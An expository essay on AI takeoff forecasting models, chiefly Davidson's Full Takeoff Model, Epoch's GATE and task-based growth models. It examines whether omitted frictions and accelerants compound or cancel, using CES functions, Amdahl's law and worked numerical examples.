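# Frictions and accelerants missing from AI takeoff models: whether they compound or cancel

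## What AI takeoff models calculate and what they leave out

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from automating a modest share of human work to matching or exceeding people at nearly all of it. Forecasts of its length range from a few months to several decades. A short takeoff would leave little time to notice and respond to dangers. A takeoff model is a set of equations that calculates the speed of takeoff or economic growth from assumptions about computing power, research and automation.

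Every AI takeoff model omits a great deal. A friction is an omitted factor that would make real progress slower than the model's result, and an accelerant is one that would make it faster. The net bias is the direction and size of the model's error from all its omissions combined. Researchers disagree about its direction. Some expect the frictions to act as bottlenecks, so that many small ones slow growth sharply. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, for example, have built growth models in which unautomated tasks hold back total output. Others expect missing accelerants, such as a new way of building AI, to offset or outweigh the frictions.

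### The Full Takeoff Model, step by step

Tom Davidson published the Full Takeoff Model in 2023. Forecasters have since revised many of its numbers, but later models reuse much of its structure, and Davidson was unusually open about its gaps. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making foundation where he did the work, he measures takeoff as the time between two milestones. At the first, AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and at the second, it could do the same for all of them. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the necessary workflow changes within a year. There must also be enough chips to run enough copies of the AI to replace everyone doing those tasks.

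The model's central quantity is effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a better algorithm trains the same system with half the arithmetic operations, effective compute has doubled. For the largest training run in the world at a given time:

effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

The growth rates of the three factors add up to the growth rate of the whole.

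Davidson then guesses how much effective compute each milestone needs, measured in operations run with 2020 algorithms. His central figures are 10³⁶ for AI that can do all cognitive tasks and 10³² for AI that can do 20% of them, a gap of four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000. The evidence for the size of this gap is thin. The improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early language models, suggests to him a gap of about five orders of magnitude, while the correlation between brain size and IQ in humans suggests about two. He treats anything from one to eight as plausible. If human investment alone raised effective compute by half an order of magnitude a year, crossing four orders would take eight years.

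AI would not stand idle during those years, though, and the next step is to work out how much a partly automated economy or laboratory can produce. Davidson uses a CES function, a formula that combines tasks into output with a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (a₁X₁^ρ + a₂X₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here Y is output, each X is the amount of one task and each a is that task's weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is above one, production can continue without any particular task. When it is below one, every task is essential, and a limited amount of any one task caps output however much the economy does of the others. Davidson's best guess is ρ = −0.5, which makes σ two thirds.

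If AI takes over half of all tasks and the workers who did them move to the other half, each remaining task has twice as many people. If AI only keeps pace on its own tasks, output doubles. If AI labour is unlimited, output rises eightfold but no further, because the human tasks limit it. Automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. Most of the gain therefore comes in the later stages of automation, with output multiplied by 1.25 to 1.95 when 20% of tasks are automated and by 4 to 64 when 75% are.

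*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three of these functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. In each, some of the work requires capital. In software research, that capital is the computers that run experiments. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour with no additional capital would raise world output about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold.

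Research effort still has to become better technology. For this Davidson takes an equation from growth economics:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^φ

In this equation, the speed at which a technology improves depends on the current research input, R, and the technology's current level, A (software efficiency, say), while δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most one. When it is below one, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of progress, since some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ is below one to reflect that ideas become harder to find. Economists call the equation semi-endogenous because growth comes from research inside the model but lasts only as long as research input keeps growing.

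Solving the equation gives a simpler rule. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, the technology doubles r times, where r = 1/(1 − φ). This number, the returns to research, decides what happens when AI does all the research itself. On a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency doubles the AI research workforce. If r is above one, the next doubling arrives sooner than the last and the loop accelerates; if r is below one, each doubling takes longer. (That is the case with λ equal to one. With a lower λ, the product λr has to exceed one.)

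Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* estimates r from historical data. Between 2006 and 2022, cumulative spending on chip research grew by about 5.4% a year, and the number of operations per dollar of graphics chips grew by about 28% a year. Dividing the second growth rate by the first gives an r of 5.2. The data for software are much worse, and Davidson chooses 1.25. In the simulation, both values decline towards zero as the technology nears its physical limits.

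At each time step, the simulation uses the size of the largest training run to calculate the share of tasks that AI can do. AI labour then joins human labour in software research, chip research and the wider economy. Better software, cheaper chips and a richer world allow a larger training run, which lets AI automate more tasks. Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, and spending then grows faster. Growth in annual spending on hardware research, for example, rises from about 4% a year to about 17%.

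In the medium case, takeoff lasts 5.0 years. Davidson also ran every case with the feedback from AI automation switched off, and the medium case then takes 14.0 years. (His summary puts that second figure at about 12.)

| Case | Years from 20% to 100%, with AI automation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, best guess | 3.7 | 16.5 |
| Medium, best guess | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| Long timelines, best guess | 15.7 | 63.6 |
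| Medium, inputs that favour a fast takeoff | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Medium, inputs that favour a slow takeoff | 27.0 | 46.5 |

Davidson estimates that AI's help gives an overall speed-up of about 2.5 times, and offers a toy model that gives the same figure, where x is the fraction of the gap still to cross. Without AI's help, the speed is always 1, so the last 80% of the gap takes 0.8 units of time. With AI's help, the speed is 1/x, which rises as x shrinks, so the same stretch takes 0.8²/2 = 0.32 units, making it 2.5 times as fast.

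The last two rows of the table show how imprecise the estimates are. The medium case ranges from under five months to 27 years when the inputs vary within the range Davidson finds plausible. An omission that shifts the answer by a third is small by comparison, but it can still matter if it shifts every case in the same direction.

### What the model leaves out

Several of the gaps make the model too fast. When AI automates a fifth of tasks in the model, the people who did them start work on the remaining tasks at once, with no retraining or unemployment. AI systems are deployed as soon as they are developed. The model also has no firms that weigh costs against profits. After the "wake up", investment grows at rates that Davidson chose based on precedents such as American defence research after the Second World War. The equations also leave out the possibility that a company captures too little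 of the value it creates to pay for its next training run.

The model also leaves out physical labour. Every task belongs either to machines and equipment or to cognitive workers whom AI can replace. This makes the forecast too fast early on, since a real economy would still need manual workers after AI could do all the cognitive work. But the model also leaves out robots that could do the manual work. Davidson expects that billions of human-level AI systems could design factories that copy themselves within a year, while in his simulation physical capital takes many decades to grow that fast. If he is right about the factories, the omission makes the forecast too slow later.

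The model also leaves out a possible accelerant: new paradigms, meaning ways of building AI that change the rate or requirements of progress instead of continuing the current trend. In the model, human-level AI arrives by scaling and improving the machine learning of the early 2020s. A better paradigm would bring it sooner. But the effect can go the other way here too. Davidson's own case for a slow takeoff includes the possibility that human-level AI *needs* a new paradigm, and the time spent looking for one would then be a friction.

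The model also leaves out AI's effect on general research. AI improves software and chips, but productivity elsewhere grows at a preset rate, so AI never speeds up work on medicines, materials or engines. Davidson thinks this omission has a modest effect at first, because doubling the inputs to production doubles output immediately, while doubling research effort only doubles the rate of invention, which takes years to double output. The model also assumes that AI labour speeds up the building of chip factories no more than it speeds up the average industry, which Davidson considers too cautious given how much demand there would be for chips.

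Some omissions could make the predicted takeoff either too fast or too slow. The model leaves out training data, which could be slow or quick to gather. It also fixes the list of tasks in the economy, although new tasks appear all the time. Davidson suggests adjusting σ to account for this: a reader who expects important new tasks that AI cannot do should lower it, and a reader who expects AI to make whole new workflows possible should raise it. This is a reasonable patch, but it uses one number to correct for two opposite errors.

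Davidson used his own judgement to adjust his simulation results for factors the model omits. He ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs and got a median takeoff of 2.9 years, with a 10th percentile of 0.8 years and a 90th percentile of 12.5. He then added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff under one year, mostly for a sudden jump in capabilities, and made takeoff generally about 30% longer to account for delays in deploying AI, reallocating workers and gathering data. His median stayed at about three years, but the 10th percentile fell to 0.3 years and the 90th rose to 20. He therefore judged that the omissions roughly cancelled at the median and widened the uncertainty in both directions, though he described his probabilities as "massively in flux".

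Later models fill some of these gaps and open others. Epoch AI, the research institute that programmed Davidson's model, followed it with *GATE* (2025), which replaces the assumed surge in investment with an imaginary planner who divides output between consumption, chips, research and other capital to maximise consumption over time. Building capital quickly costs extra. *GATE* has two extreme settings for displaced workers: either they all move smoothly to other tasks or they all leave the labour force for good. The reality is presumably somewhere between. Users can also add uncertainty about AI's future abilities, or have investors undervalue research that benefits others; both options tend to restrain investment. *GATE* still leaves out data, new tasks and any productivity growth that does not come from AI.

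The AI Futures Model, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is narrower but more detailed. It extrapolates the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, up to the point where AI can do all the coding in AI research, and it combines human and AI coding with a CES function. It has no equations for the wider economy, and the group adjusts its output by judgement for some of the factors it omits.

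### Omissions that the data already contain

An absorbed omission is a factor that has no term of its own in a model but whose past effect is already included in a parameter fitted to historical data. Some frictions are absorbed omissions, so a long list of frictions does not by itself show that a forecast is too fast.

Davidson works through one case in which leaving out a friction, the duplication of research effort, does not change the forecast. Suppose he ignores duplication and sets λ to one. From the chip data he gets r = 5.2, and if cumulative research spending later grows at 17% a year, he forecasts that operations per dollar will grow at 5.2 × 17%, or 88%. Now suppose duplication is severe and λ is one half. The same historical progress must then have come from a smaller effective research input, so the fitted r doubles to 10.4. The forecast is ½ × 10.4 × 17%, which is also 88%.

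The calculation above holds only if research input grows at a steady rate. If spending suddenly accelerates, as it does after investors "wake up", duplication lengthens the lag before progress speeds up, so a model that omits duplication predicts the speedup too early.

The same reasoning covers accelerants. The fitted r already reflects whatever went wrong in chip research between 2006 and 2022, and whatever went unexpectedly well. Anyone who thinks the forecast is too slow because it ignores breakthroughs therefore has to argue that breakthroughs will become more frequent or larger, and anyone who thinks it is too fast because experiments fail and factories open late has to argue that these problems will get worse.

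This defence has limits. What a parameter absorbs depends on the years of data used to fit it. Davidson's data give an r for chips of 7.1 from 1970 to 2008 and 4.3 from 2008 to 2018, which would change the forecast of 88% to 121% or 73% respectively. Some parameters absorb little or nothing. The gap between 20% and 100% automation has no historical series because nobody has crossed it, and no fitted number includes the cost of moving a fifth of the world's cognitive workers to new tasks within a few years. Omissions that affect those parts of the model therefore distort the forecast by their full amount.

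### Three outputs, three possible errors

A takeoff model produces at least three kinds of result: the date of a milestone, the time between milestones, and the rate of economic growth. The same omission can shift these results in different directions, so calling a model "too fast" means little unless the critic says which result they mean.

If the gap in Davidson's model is wider than four orders of magnitude and the requirement for full automation stays at 10³⁶ operations, takeoff lasts longer but full automation comes sooner. This is because AI that can do 20% of tasks arrives earlier and has longer to help with research.

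More strangely, the shape of his automation curve makes the first tasks easier to automate when the last ones are assumed to be harder. He sets the distance, in orders of magnitude, from about 1% of tasks to 20% at half the distance from 20% to 100%. If the hardest tasks turn out to need 10³⁹ operations and the 20% mark stays at 10³², the formula alone lowers the requirement for the first 1% from 10³⁰ to about 10²⁸·⁵.

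How deployment delays affect the length of takeoff depends on the milestones used to measure it. If both milestones are capabilities, Davidson expects delays to lengthen takeoff, because early AI does less to speed up later AI. If both are effects on the economy, takeoff may be shorter than the model predicts, since stronger systems could face shorter delays than weak ones. If takeoff starts when AI actually adds $10 trillion a year to world output and ends when AI becomes *capable* of overpowering humanity, delays postpone only the start, so the measured interval shrinks and could even be negative.

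Forecast economic growth can change without a matching change in the dates of AI milestones or the intervals between them. In Davidson's model, a shortage of physical capital can limit world output while AI's cognitive abilities keep improving. Leaving AI out of general research lowers the growth forecast further but changes the date of full automation much less, because that date depends on software and chip research, where the model already includes AI.

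## Four ways in which small frictions can combine

Two different arguments lead from many small frictions to a slow takeoff. In one, frictions multiply, so ten minor losses make a large one. In the other, output is limited by the weakest link, so a single bad task holds back the total however well people or machines do the rest. Writers on takeoff often treat these as the same argument. Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, says that the worst performer sets the level of productivity in the O-ring model, although the economist Michael Kremer's model multiplies the qualities of all tasks. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) also presents the O-ring theory and weak links as a single theory. But ten frictions of 10% each leave 35% of output if they multiply, and 90% if only the weakest link matters.

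### Ten frictions of 10% each

| How the frictions combine | What each friction does | Result of all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Successive losses on the same output | Removes 10% of what is left | 35% of output remains |
| Tasks in fixed proportions | Cuts one task by 10% | 90% of output remains |
| Stages one after another | Makes one stage 10% longer | Total time rises by 10% |
| Stages at the same time | Makes one stage 10% longer | Total time rises by 10%, all of it from the longest stage |

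Successive losses work like a series of filters. If 100 drug candidates face ten tests in a row and each test rejects a tenth of the candidates that reach it, about 35 (100 × 0.9¹⁰) pass all ten.

With fixed proportions, every unit of output needs a set amount of each task, as a car needs one engine and four wheels. If ten tasks each fall 10% short, output is 90% of what was planned. An eleventh friction that caused a 10% shortfall in another task would not reduce output further. If one task falls 30% short, output drops to 70% and the smaller shortfalls have no effect.

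Removing a single friction is one way to tell these two rules apart. Under successive losses, output rises from 35% to 39%. Under fixed proportions, it stays at 90% until all ten frictions are removed. In this sense, hurdles to AI's economic impact are "stronger together than they are apart", as Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang write in *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (The Gradient, 2023). They argue that AI must transform every essential sector before growth can take off, which does not imply that the losses from the separate hurdles multiply.

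The same applies to the economist Matt Clancy's prediction, quoted in *The Beautiful Bottleneck*, that "a billion little bottlenecks" will slow the rate at which AI takes over tasks. The article's example is a chain of physiotherapy clinics that replaces its copywriter with ChatGPT. The marketer then becomes the bottleneck, followed by the administrative assistant and finally the physiotherapists. Only one bottleneck limits the clinics at a time, so having more of them means it takes longer to remove them all, but doesn't increase the loss at any given moment.

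When stages follow one another, making each take 10% longer makes the whole project take 10% longer, whatever the lengths of the stages. Ten frictions of 10% each would make the project 2.6 times as long (1.1¹⁰) only if each one stretched the whole project, including the delays added by the others. A staff shortage and an unreliable computer network might do this, since both slow every stage.

When stages run at the same time, the longest one sets the finishing date. Suppose a data centre needs 20 months for the building, 12 for the chips and 30 for the power connection. The project takes 33 months if everything takes 10% longer, but still 30 if only the building and the chips do.

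All of this assumes steady losses, and intermittent ones can behave quite differently. If a factory needs ten inputs at once and each is missing on 10% of days, it runs 90% of the time when they are all missing on the same days, 35% when the shortages are unrelated, and never when no two coincide. Fixed proportions can therefore produce as much compounding as successive losses, or more, depending on how far the shortages overlap.

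### The CES function as the general case

The CES function in Davidson's model covers fixed proportions and a range of milder cases. *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (Jones, 2010) notes that statisticians call it the power mean. With weights that add up to one, it is an ordinary average of the tasks when ρ = 1, and it moves towards the smallest as ρ falls. The table applies it to ten equally important tasks.

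| σ | ρ | Type of average | All ten tasks lose 10% | One task loses 50% | One task loses 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 1 | Arithmetic mean | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | Geometric mean | 90% | 93% | 63% |
| 2/3 | −0.5 | Davidson's best guess | 90% | 92% | 28% |
| 1/2 | −1 | Harmonic mean | 90% | 91% | 9% |
| 0 | −∞ | Minimum | 90% | 50% | 1% |

The column for ten equal losses is the same all the way down. The function has constant returns, meaning that doubling every task doubles output, so a common factor of 0.9 comes straight out of the formula:

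(a₁(0.9X₁)^ρ + a₂(0.9X₂)^ρ + …)^(1/ρ) = 0.9 × (a₁X₁^ρ + a₂X₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ)

Equal losses on every task therefore do not compound, even when every task is essential. A low σ makes *uneven* losses damaging. With Davidson's value, one task that almost stops reduces output far more than ten tasks that each fall slightly short. This weakens the case for using this function to show that many small frictions slow growth sharply.

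Multiplying tasks together doesn't by itself produce compounding either. The geometric mean raises each of the ten tasks to the power of one tenth before multiplying them, so if every task falls to 90%, output also falls to 90%. Output falls to 35% only if each task has an exponent of one, but doubling all ten would then raise output 1,024-fold. That is implausible for quantities of work, though quality can behave this way when any mistake ruins the product.

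Jones finds that an economy can also reduce the effect of its weak links by moving resources to them. In his model, when inputs combine in fixed proportions and each sector gets the same resources, the least productive sector has a disastrous effect because output depends on the minimum productivity. If markets move workers and equipment to that sector, output depends instead on the harmonic mean of the sectors' productivities. In the ten-task example, halving productivity on one task then reduces output by 9% instead of 50%.

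But Jones also describes a way for equal losses to compound. Firms use each other's products as inputs. Poor electricity supply, for example, raises costs in banking and construction, which makes it harder to finance and build new dams. Assuming that inputs from other firms are worth about half of gross output and that capital's share is one third, he calculates a multiplier of three. A 10% loss of productivity in every sector would then leave long-run output per worker at 0.9³, or 73%, regardless of the number of sectors. The loss compounds because goods pass through production repeatedly and lose another 10% each time.

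Nobody knows which row of the table describes AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ between computing power and researchers' labour using two measures of compute. With total research compute, the estimate is 2.58, so researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips. With the number of experiments that the compute allows at the scale of leading models, the estimate is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which compute and labour are needed in fixed proportions.

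### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave the harmonic mean its best-known application in 1967. Suppose a job takes 100 hours and a new tool does 95 of those hours' work a hundred times faster. That part now takes 0.95 hours and the rest still takes 5, so the job takes 5.95 hours and goes about 17 times faster. Even an infinitely fast tool would leave the 5 hours, so the speedup can never exceed 20. In general, if a share p of the original time becomes s times faster:

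speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Ramani and Wang's example of an economy that writes essays and constructs buildings fits this formula. They suggest that making writing 100 times faster only doubles the economy, which is what the formula gives if writing takes half the work. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) guesses that AI can address perhaps 30% of what holds back commercial aviation. Perfect AI would then speed up aviation progress by a factor of about 1.4, because prototypes, physical tests and fleet replacement would take as long as before.

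Under this formula, a very large speedup is possible only if AI speeds up nearly all of the work. Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, applies the formula to a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI eventually speeds up AI research 250-fold and then 2,000-fold. The work that AI does not speed up must have taken less than 0.4% of the original time for a 250-fold speedup, and less than 0.05% for a 2,000-fold speedup.

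The scenario's forecasters had already answered that progress depends on more than time. If running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up, then under Amdahl's law the pace of research can at most double. But if AI also chooses much better experiments, researchers learn more from each one, and the pace of progress could more than double. Newman replied that AI research involves many activities and that overall progress is "not simply the product" of progress in each.

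Commenters then pointed out that he had misunderstood the milestones. The scenario's "superhuman AI researcher" must match the best people at practically everything their research involves, so little slow human work would remain. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman accepted this, though he still found the speedups hard to believe. Under this reading, the hard tasks still add to the time it takes to build such a researcher, but they don't limit its speed once it exists.

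Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same. Gustafson's law, from 1988, keeps the time fixed and lets the job grow. If a machine with 100 processors spends 5% of its time on steps that can't be split among processors, it completes about 95 times as much work as a single processor would in that time. (Ramani and Wang attribute the limit imposed by sequential steps to Gustafson's law, but it comes from Amdahl's.) Cheap AI labour could likewise allow much larger research projects, if the extra work is worth doing.

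### Lower output, later output and slower growth

A friction's long-run effect depends on whether it reduces output once, delays it or slows its growth. Suppose output starts at 100 and grows by 10% a year.

| Friction | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 673 | 11,739 |
| Output 10% lower throughout | 605 | 10,565 |
| Everything happens a year later | 612 | 10,672 |
| Growth of 9% a year instead of 10% | 560 | 7,436 |

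When output grows 10% a year, a 10% loss of output and a one-year delay have nearly the same effect, and the percentage loss from either stays the same over time. The percentage loss from slower growth keeps increasing. Ten successive 10% cuts to the growth rate would lower it from 10% to 3.5% a year, and output after 50 years would be about 5% of what it would have been without them.

In a software intelligence explosion, where AI improves its own software on a fixed stock of chips, a friction can slow progress without changing whether it accelerates. Forethought, a research organisation, makes this argument about data shortages in a 2026 article. Suppose AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman and one more month to reach superintelligence. If a shortage makes each step 50% longer, the steps take six months and one and a half months, so the second is still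 four times as fast as the first.

A friction that lowers r, the returns to research, is more serious. With Davidson's value of 1.25 for software r, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 13% less time than the one before. Forethought considers it possible that algorithms would improve only half as fast if the computing power for training stopped growing, which would halve r. With r at 0.625, each doubling would take about 52% longer than the one before.

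Small frictions can turn acceleration into slowdown if r starts only slightly above one. Three successive 10% cuts would bring r from 1.25 to 0.91, but from 5 to only about 3.6. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists shortages of human labour, computing power and data as possible reasons for the feedback to weaken, but any of these shortages could instead just lengthen each step.

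A weakest-link limit can either slow an explosion or prevent it. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) assumes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the tools for dividing and coordinating their work. If the tools improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual forecast holds. If they improve more slowly, the explosion is slower, and if they improve slowly enough, growth may be faster than today's but never accelerate indefinitely.

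Some frictions grow as AI progresses. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert expects more waste and repetition as companies put more computing power and AI agents on a problem, so he expects progress to look more linear than exponential. Leicht argues in *Homeostatic AI Progress* that faster progress brings more organisational strain and public backlash. Leicht's frictions would partly offset other frictions rather than compound with them, because anything else that slows AI also reduces the strain and backlash.

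### Drug approval, power, adoption and data

Frictions in drug development combine in three ways, depending on what one measures. The time it takes to develop one drug is the sum of its stages. AI may design a candidate in hours, as Duraisamy notes, but synthesis and trials still take years. If discovery took four years and everything after it eight, instant discovery would make the whole process 1.5 times as fast. The number of new drugs a year depends on the weakest link. Cowen points out that ten times as many good ideas achieve little if the regulator approves drugs at the old rate. The share of candidates that reach patients depends on successive losses, since each trial eliminates some of the survivors of the last.

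Chips and electricity work in fixed proportions, because a chip without power does nothing. A 10% shortage of both leaves 90% of the computing power, not 81%. A data centre's power supply is one of several construction stages that run at the same time, so it delays the project only if it finishes last. A constant lead time delays computing power without slowing its growth, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes lead times that grow with project size. xAI built its 300-megawatt Colossus cluster in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years. If each larger project takes longer than the last, computing power grows more slowly.

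Slow adoption mostly delays AI's economic effects. Cowen notes that electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, though he expects AI to be faster. Where customers can switch to a competitor, a firm that refuses to use AI costs the economy little more than that firm's own share of the gain. But a regulator or power company that refuses to use AI can hold up everyone who depends on it. None of this directly slows research inside an AI company, which can use its own systems before other firms adopt them. Slow adoption can still slow research indirectly by reducing the revenue that pays for chips.

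Data shortages have different effects at different times. At first, a lack of examples of AI research could delay the point at which AI can do that research. During a software intelligence explosion, AI would invent techniques that no human had written about, and would need better training data than human experts can provide. Forethought expects these problems to slow progress but would be surprised if they more than doubled the length of the explosion. Afterwards, AI would need data about ordinary jobs, which would again cause a delay. Forethought estimates that 1,000 people in each job could record 300 years' worth of experience in four months. The larger uncertainty is whether companies would share their data.

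### What compounding requires

Small frictions compound only if they reduce the same output and each reduces what remains after the others. Slow hospitals and slow chip factories don't meet the first condition if the question is how fast AI software improves. Two frictions can also reduce the same output without each reducing what remains after the other.

In its January 2026 Economic Index report, for example, Anthropic used the time its Claude models saved on tasks in a million conversations to estimate that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for a decade. It then allowed for two frictions: Claude sometimes fails, and the tasks within a job are hard to substitute for one another (σ = 0.5). It did the same for companies that connect Claude to their own software.

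| Added productivity growth, percentage points a year | Conversations | Companies' software |
|---|---|---|
| Neither friction | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Failures only | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Hard-to-substitute tasks only | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Both, as estimated | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Both, if the losses had multiplied | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The combined loss is smaller than multiplying the two effects would give, because once the tasks that AI does not speed up limit a job, failures on the faster tasks reduce output only a little more. These estimates come from a model of the economy, not observed growth, but they show how much two frictions can overlap even when both reduce the same output.

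The same mistake is common in forecasts that multiply probabilities. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%. After Trump had passed four, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance, while prediction markets implied 74%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that each probability should assume that all the earlier stages have succeeded. In his view, forecasters who do not adjust enough for this, or who overlook other routes to the result, can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages.

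Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied a series of such probabilities in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023). When a reader objected that cheap AI and large-scale chip production tend to occur together, they agreed but said their 46% for chip production already allowed for this, since it assumed success at the earlier steps and would otherwise have been much lower. Estimates of losses need the same adjustment. If late chip deliveries have already left a data centre a tenth smaller than planned, a power shortage adds only the loss from chips that arrived but can't be run.

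## Growth models in which tasks not yet automated limit output

The most developed case for slow growth comes from economists who model automation task by task, with the remaining human tasks limiting output. The idea goes back to William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with rapid productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while services that improve slowly take up more of it. In what is now called the Baumol effect, slow-improving activities hold back overall growth because they take a growing share of costs as everything else becomes cheap.

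Suppose an economy has two tasks that each account for half of all costs, and workers can move freely between them. A new tool then cuts the cost of the first task to a hundredth of what it was. If the elasticity of substitution between the tasks (σ) is 0.5, people use only ten times as much of the first task relative to the second, so its share of costs falls from 50% to 9%. A further 1% improvement in the first task then raises output by only 0.09%, compared with 0.5% before the tool arrived.

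In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 book chapter, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this reasoning to AI. They argue that growth may depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". In their model, people do each task until machines can do it. If firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, growth settles at a steady rate. The share of tasks that machines do approaches 100%, yet the owners of machines receive only about a third of income in the simulation. Workers earn the rest, even though they do fewer and fewer tasks.

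That result helps explain why electric power, engines, antibiotics and computers did not visibly raise the long-run growth rate in the United States. Income per person there has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, as Conversable Economist notes, though growth might have slowed without those technologies.

Aghion and colleagues then let AI automate research as well. Suppose AI takes over a fixed share of research tasks, σ is below one and ideas become harder to find. The remaining human researchers soon limit progress, so research gets a one-time boost and growth later returns to its earlier rate. If AI keeps taking over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks, growth stays higher but doesn't explode. If AI takes over *all* of them, better technology increases both output and research without any human limit, and income in the equations becomes infinite at a finite date. In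 practice, growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it. If σ equals one, growth can explode when machines do only half the tasks, provided ideas raise output strongly enough.

### Where past productivity growth came from

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on this kind of model. Their production function is the CES function with two additions:

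Y = Z × (a₁X₁^ρ + a₂X₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), where Xᵢ = bᵢKᵢ + cᵢLᵢ

Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the capital and labour that work on task i. One unit of capital can do an amount bᵢ of the task, and one worker can do cᵢ. Z covers everything else that affects productivity, such as better product quality or money going to the wrong firms. Machines and workers are perfect substitutes within a task, but tasks are hard to substitute for one another; the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 0.3 in the March 2026 version. The list of tasks never changes, so a satellite-guided tractor counts as a new way to do the old task of tilling soil.

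A firm gives each task to whichever is cheaper, a machine or a worker. If a machine rents for $20 an hour and does four units of a task per hour, each unit costs $5. If a worker earns $30 an hour and does five units per hour, each unit costs $6, so the firm automates the task. In general, the firm automates task i when bᵢ/cᵢ is at least r/w, where bᵢ and cᵢ are the units a machine and a worker do per hour, r is the rental price of capital, and w is the wage.

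Under this rule, if machines improve gradually, a firm switches from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people do.

To measure that gain, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly firms had automated tasks. Official statistics don't record this, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. For each industry, the tool listed at least 100 essential tasks and estimated how far firms had automated each one at intervals of about a decade. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

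Output per worker, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. Automation raises this figure even if nobody gets better at their work, because the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks. In the model, this effect equals the automation rate divided by 1 − σ, which is 1.7%/0.7, or about 2.4% a year. Workers' own improvement and Z together therefore contributed roughly −0.1% a year.

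Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more capital and labour cannot explain, was 1.2% a year. Better machines must therefore account for nearly all of it. Jones and Tonetti calculate that capital's productivity on its tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity on theirs. In the five individual industries they studied, the gap ranges from 3.2 points in agriculture to 9.5 in computers.

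These are minimum estimates only if firms tend to automate tasks with above-average labour costs. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950. Machines would have kept improving at their historical pace, but only on the third of tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that their share of costs fell almost to zero, and further improvements would have added almost nothing to output. They calculate that the private business sector would have lost 87% of its total factor productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. Stopping automation in 1987 removes 57% of the car industry's later growth and 20% of the computer industry's. They acknowledge that the calculation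 assumes inventors would have worked just as hard on machines that nobody could put to new uses.

Jones and Tonetti also call their use of ChatGPT to estimate the automation rate a "heroic measurement". In their own checks, halving that rate shrinks the gap between machines and workers in private business from 3.6 points to 0.1 and makes it negative in software. Their main historical finding therefore holds only if ChatGPT's estimate is off by much less than a factor of two. They plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to estimate the error.

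### The ceiling on output

A simpler calculation gives the most that an economy can gain from automating some of its tasks. It follows from the production function that Aghion and colleagues use. Suppose people do all the tasks at first, the tasks are equally important and output is 1. Machines then do a share α of the tasks in unlimited amounts. Since ρ is negative when σ is below one, an unlimited X makes X^ρ zero, and those tasks drop out of the sum. If the displaced workers spread evenly over the other tasks, each of these gets 1/(1 − α) times as much labour as before. Output is then

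[(1 − α) × (1/(1 − α))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = (1 − α)^(1/ρ − 1) = (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

If the displaced workers are idle because they cannot move to other tasks, the exponent is −σ/(1 − σ) instead. When σ is two thirds, the first formula gives Davidson's upper limit of 1/(1 − x)³.

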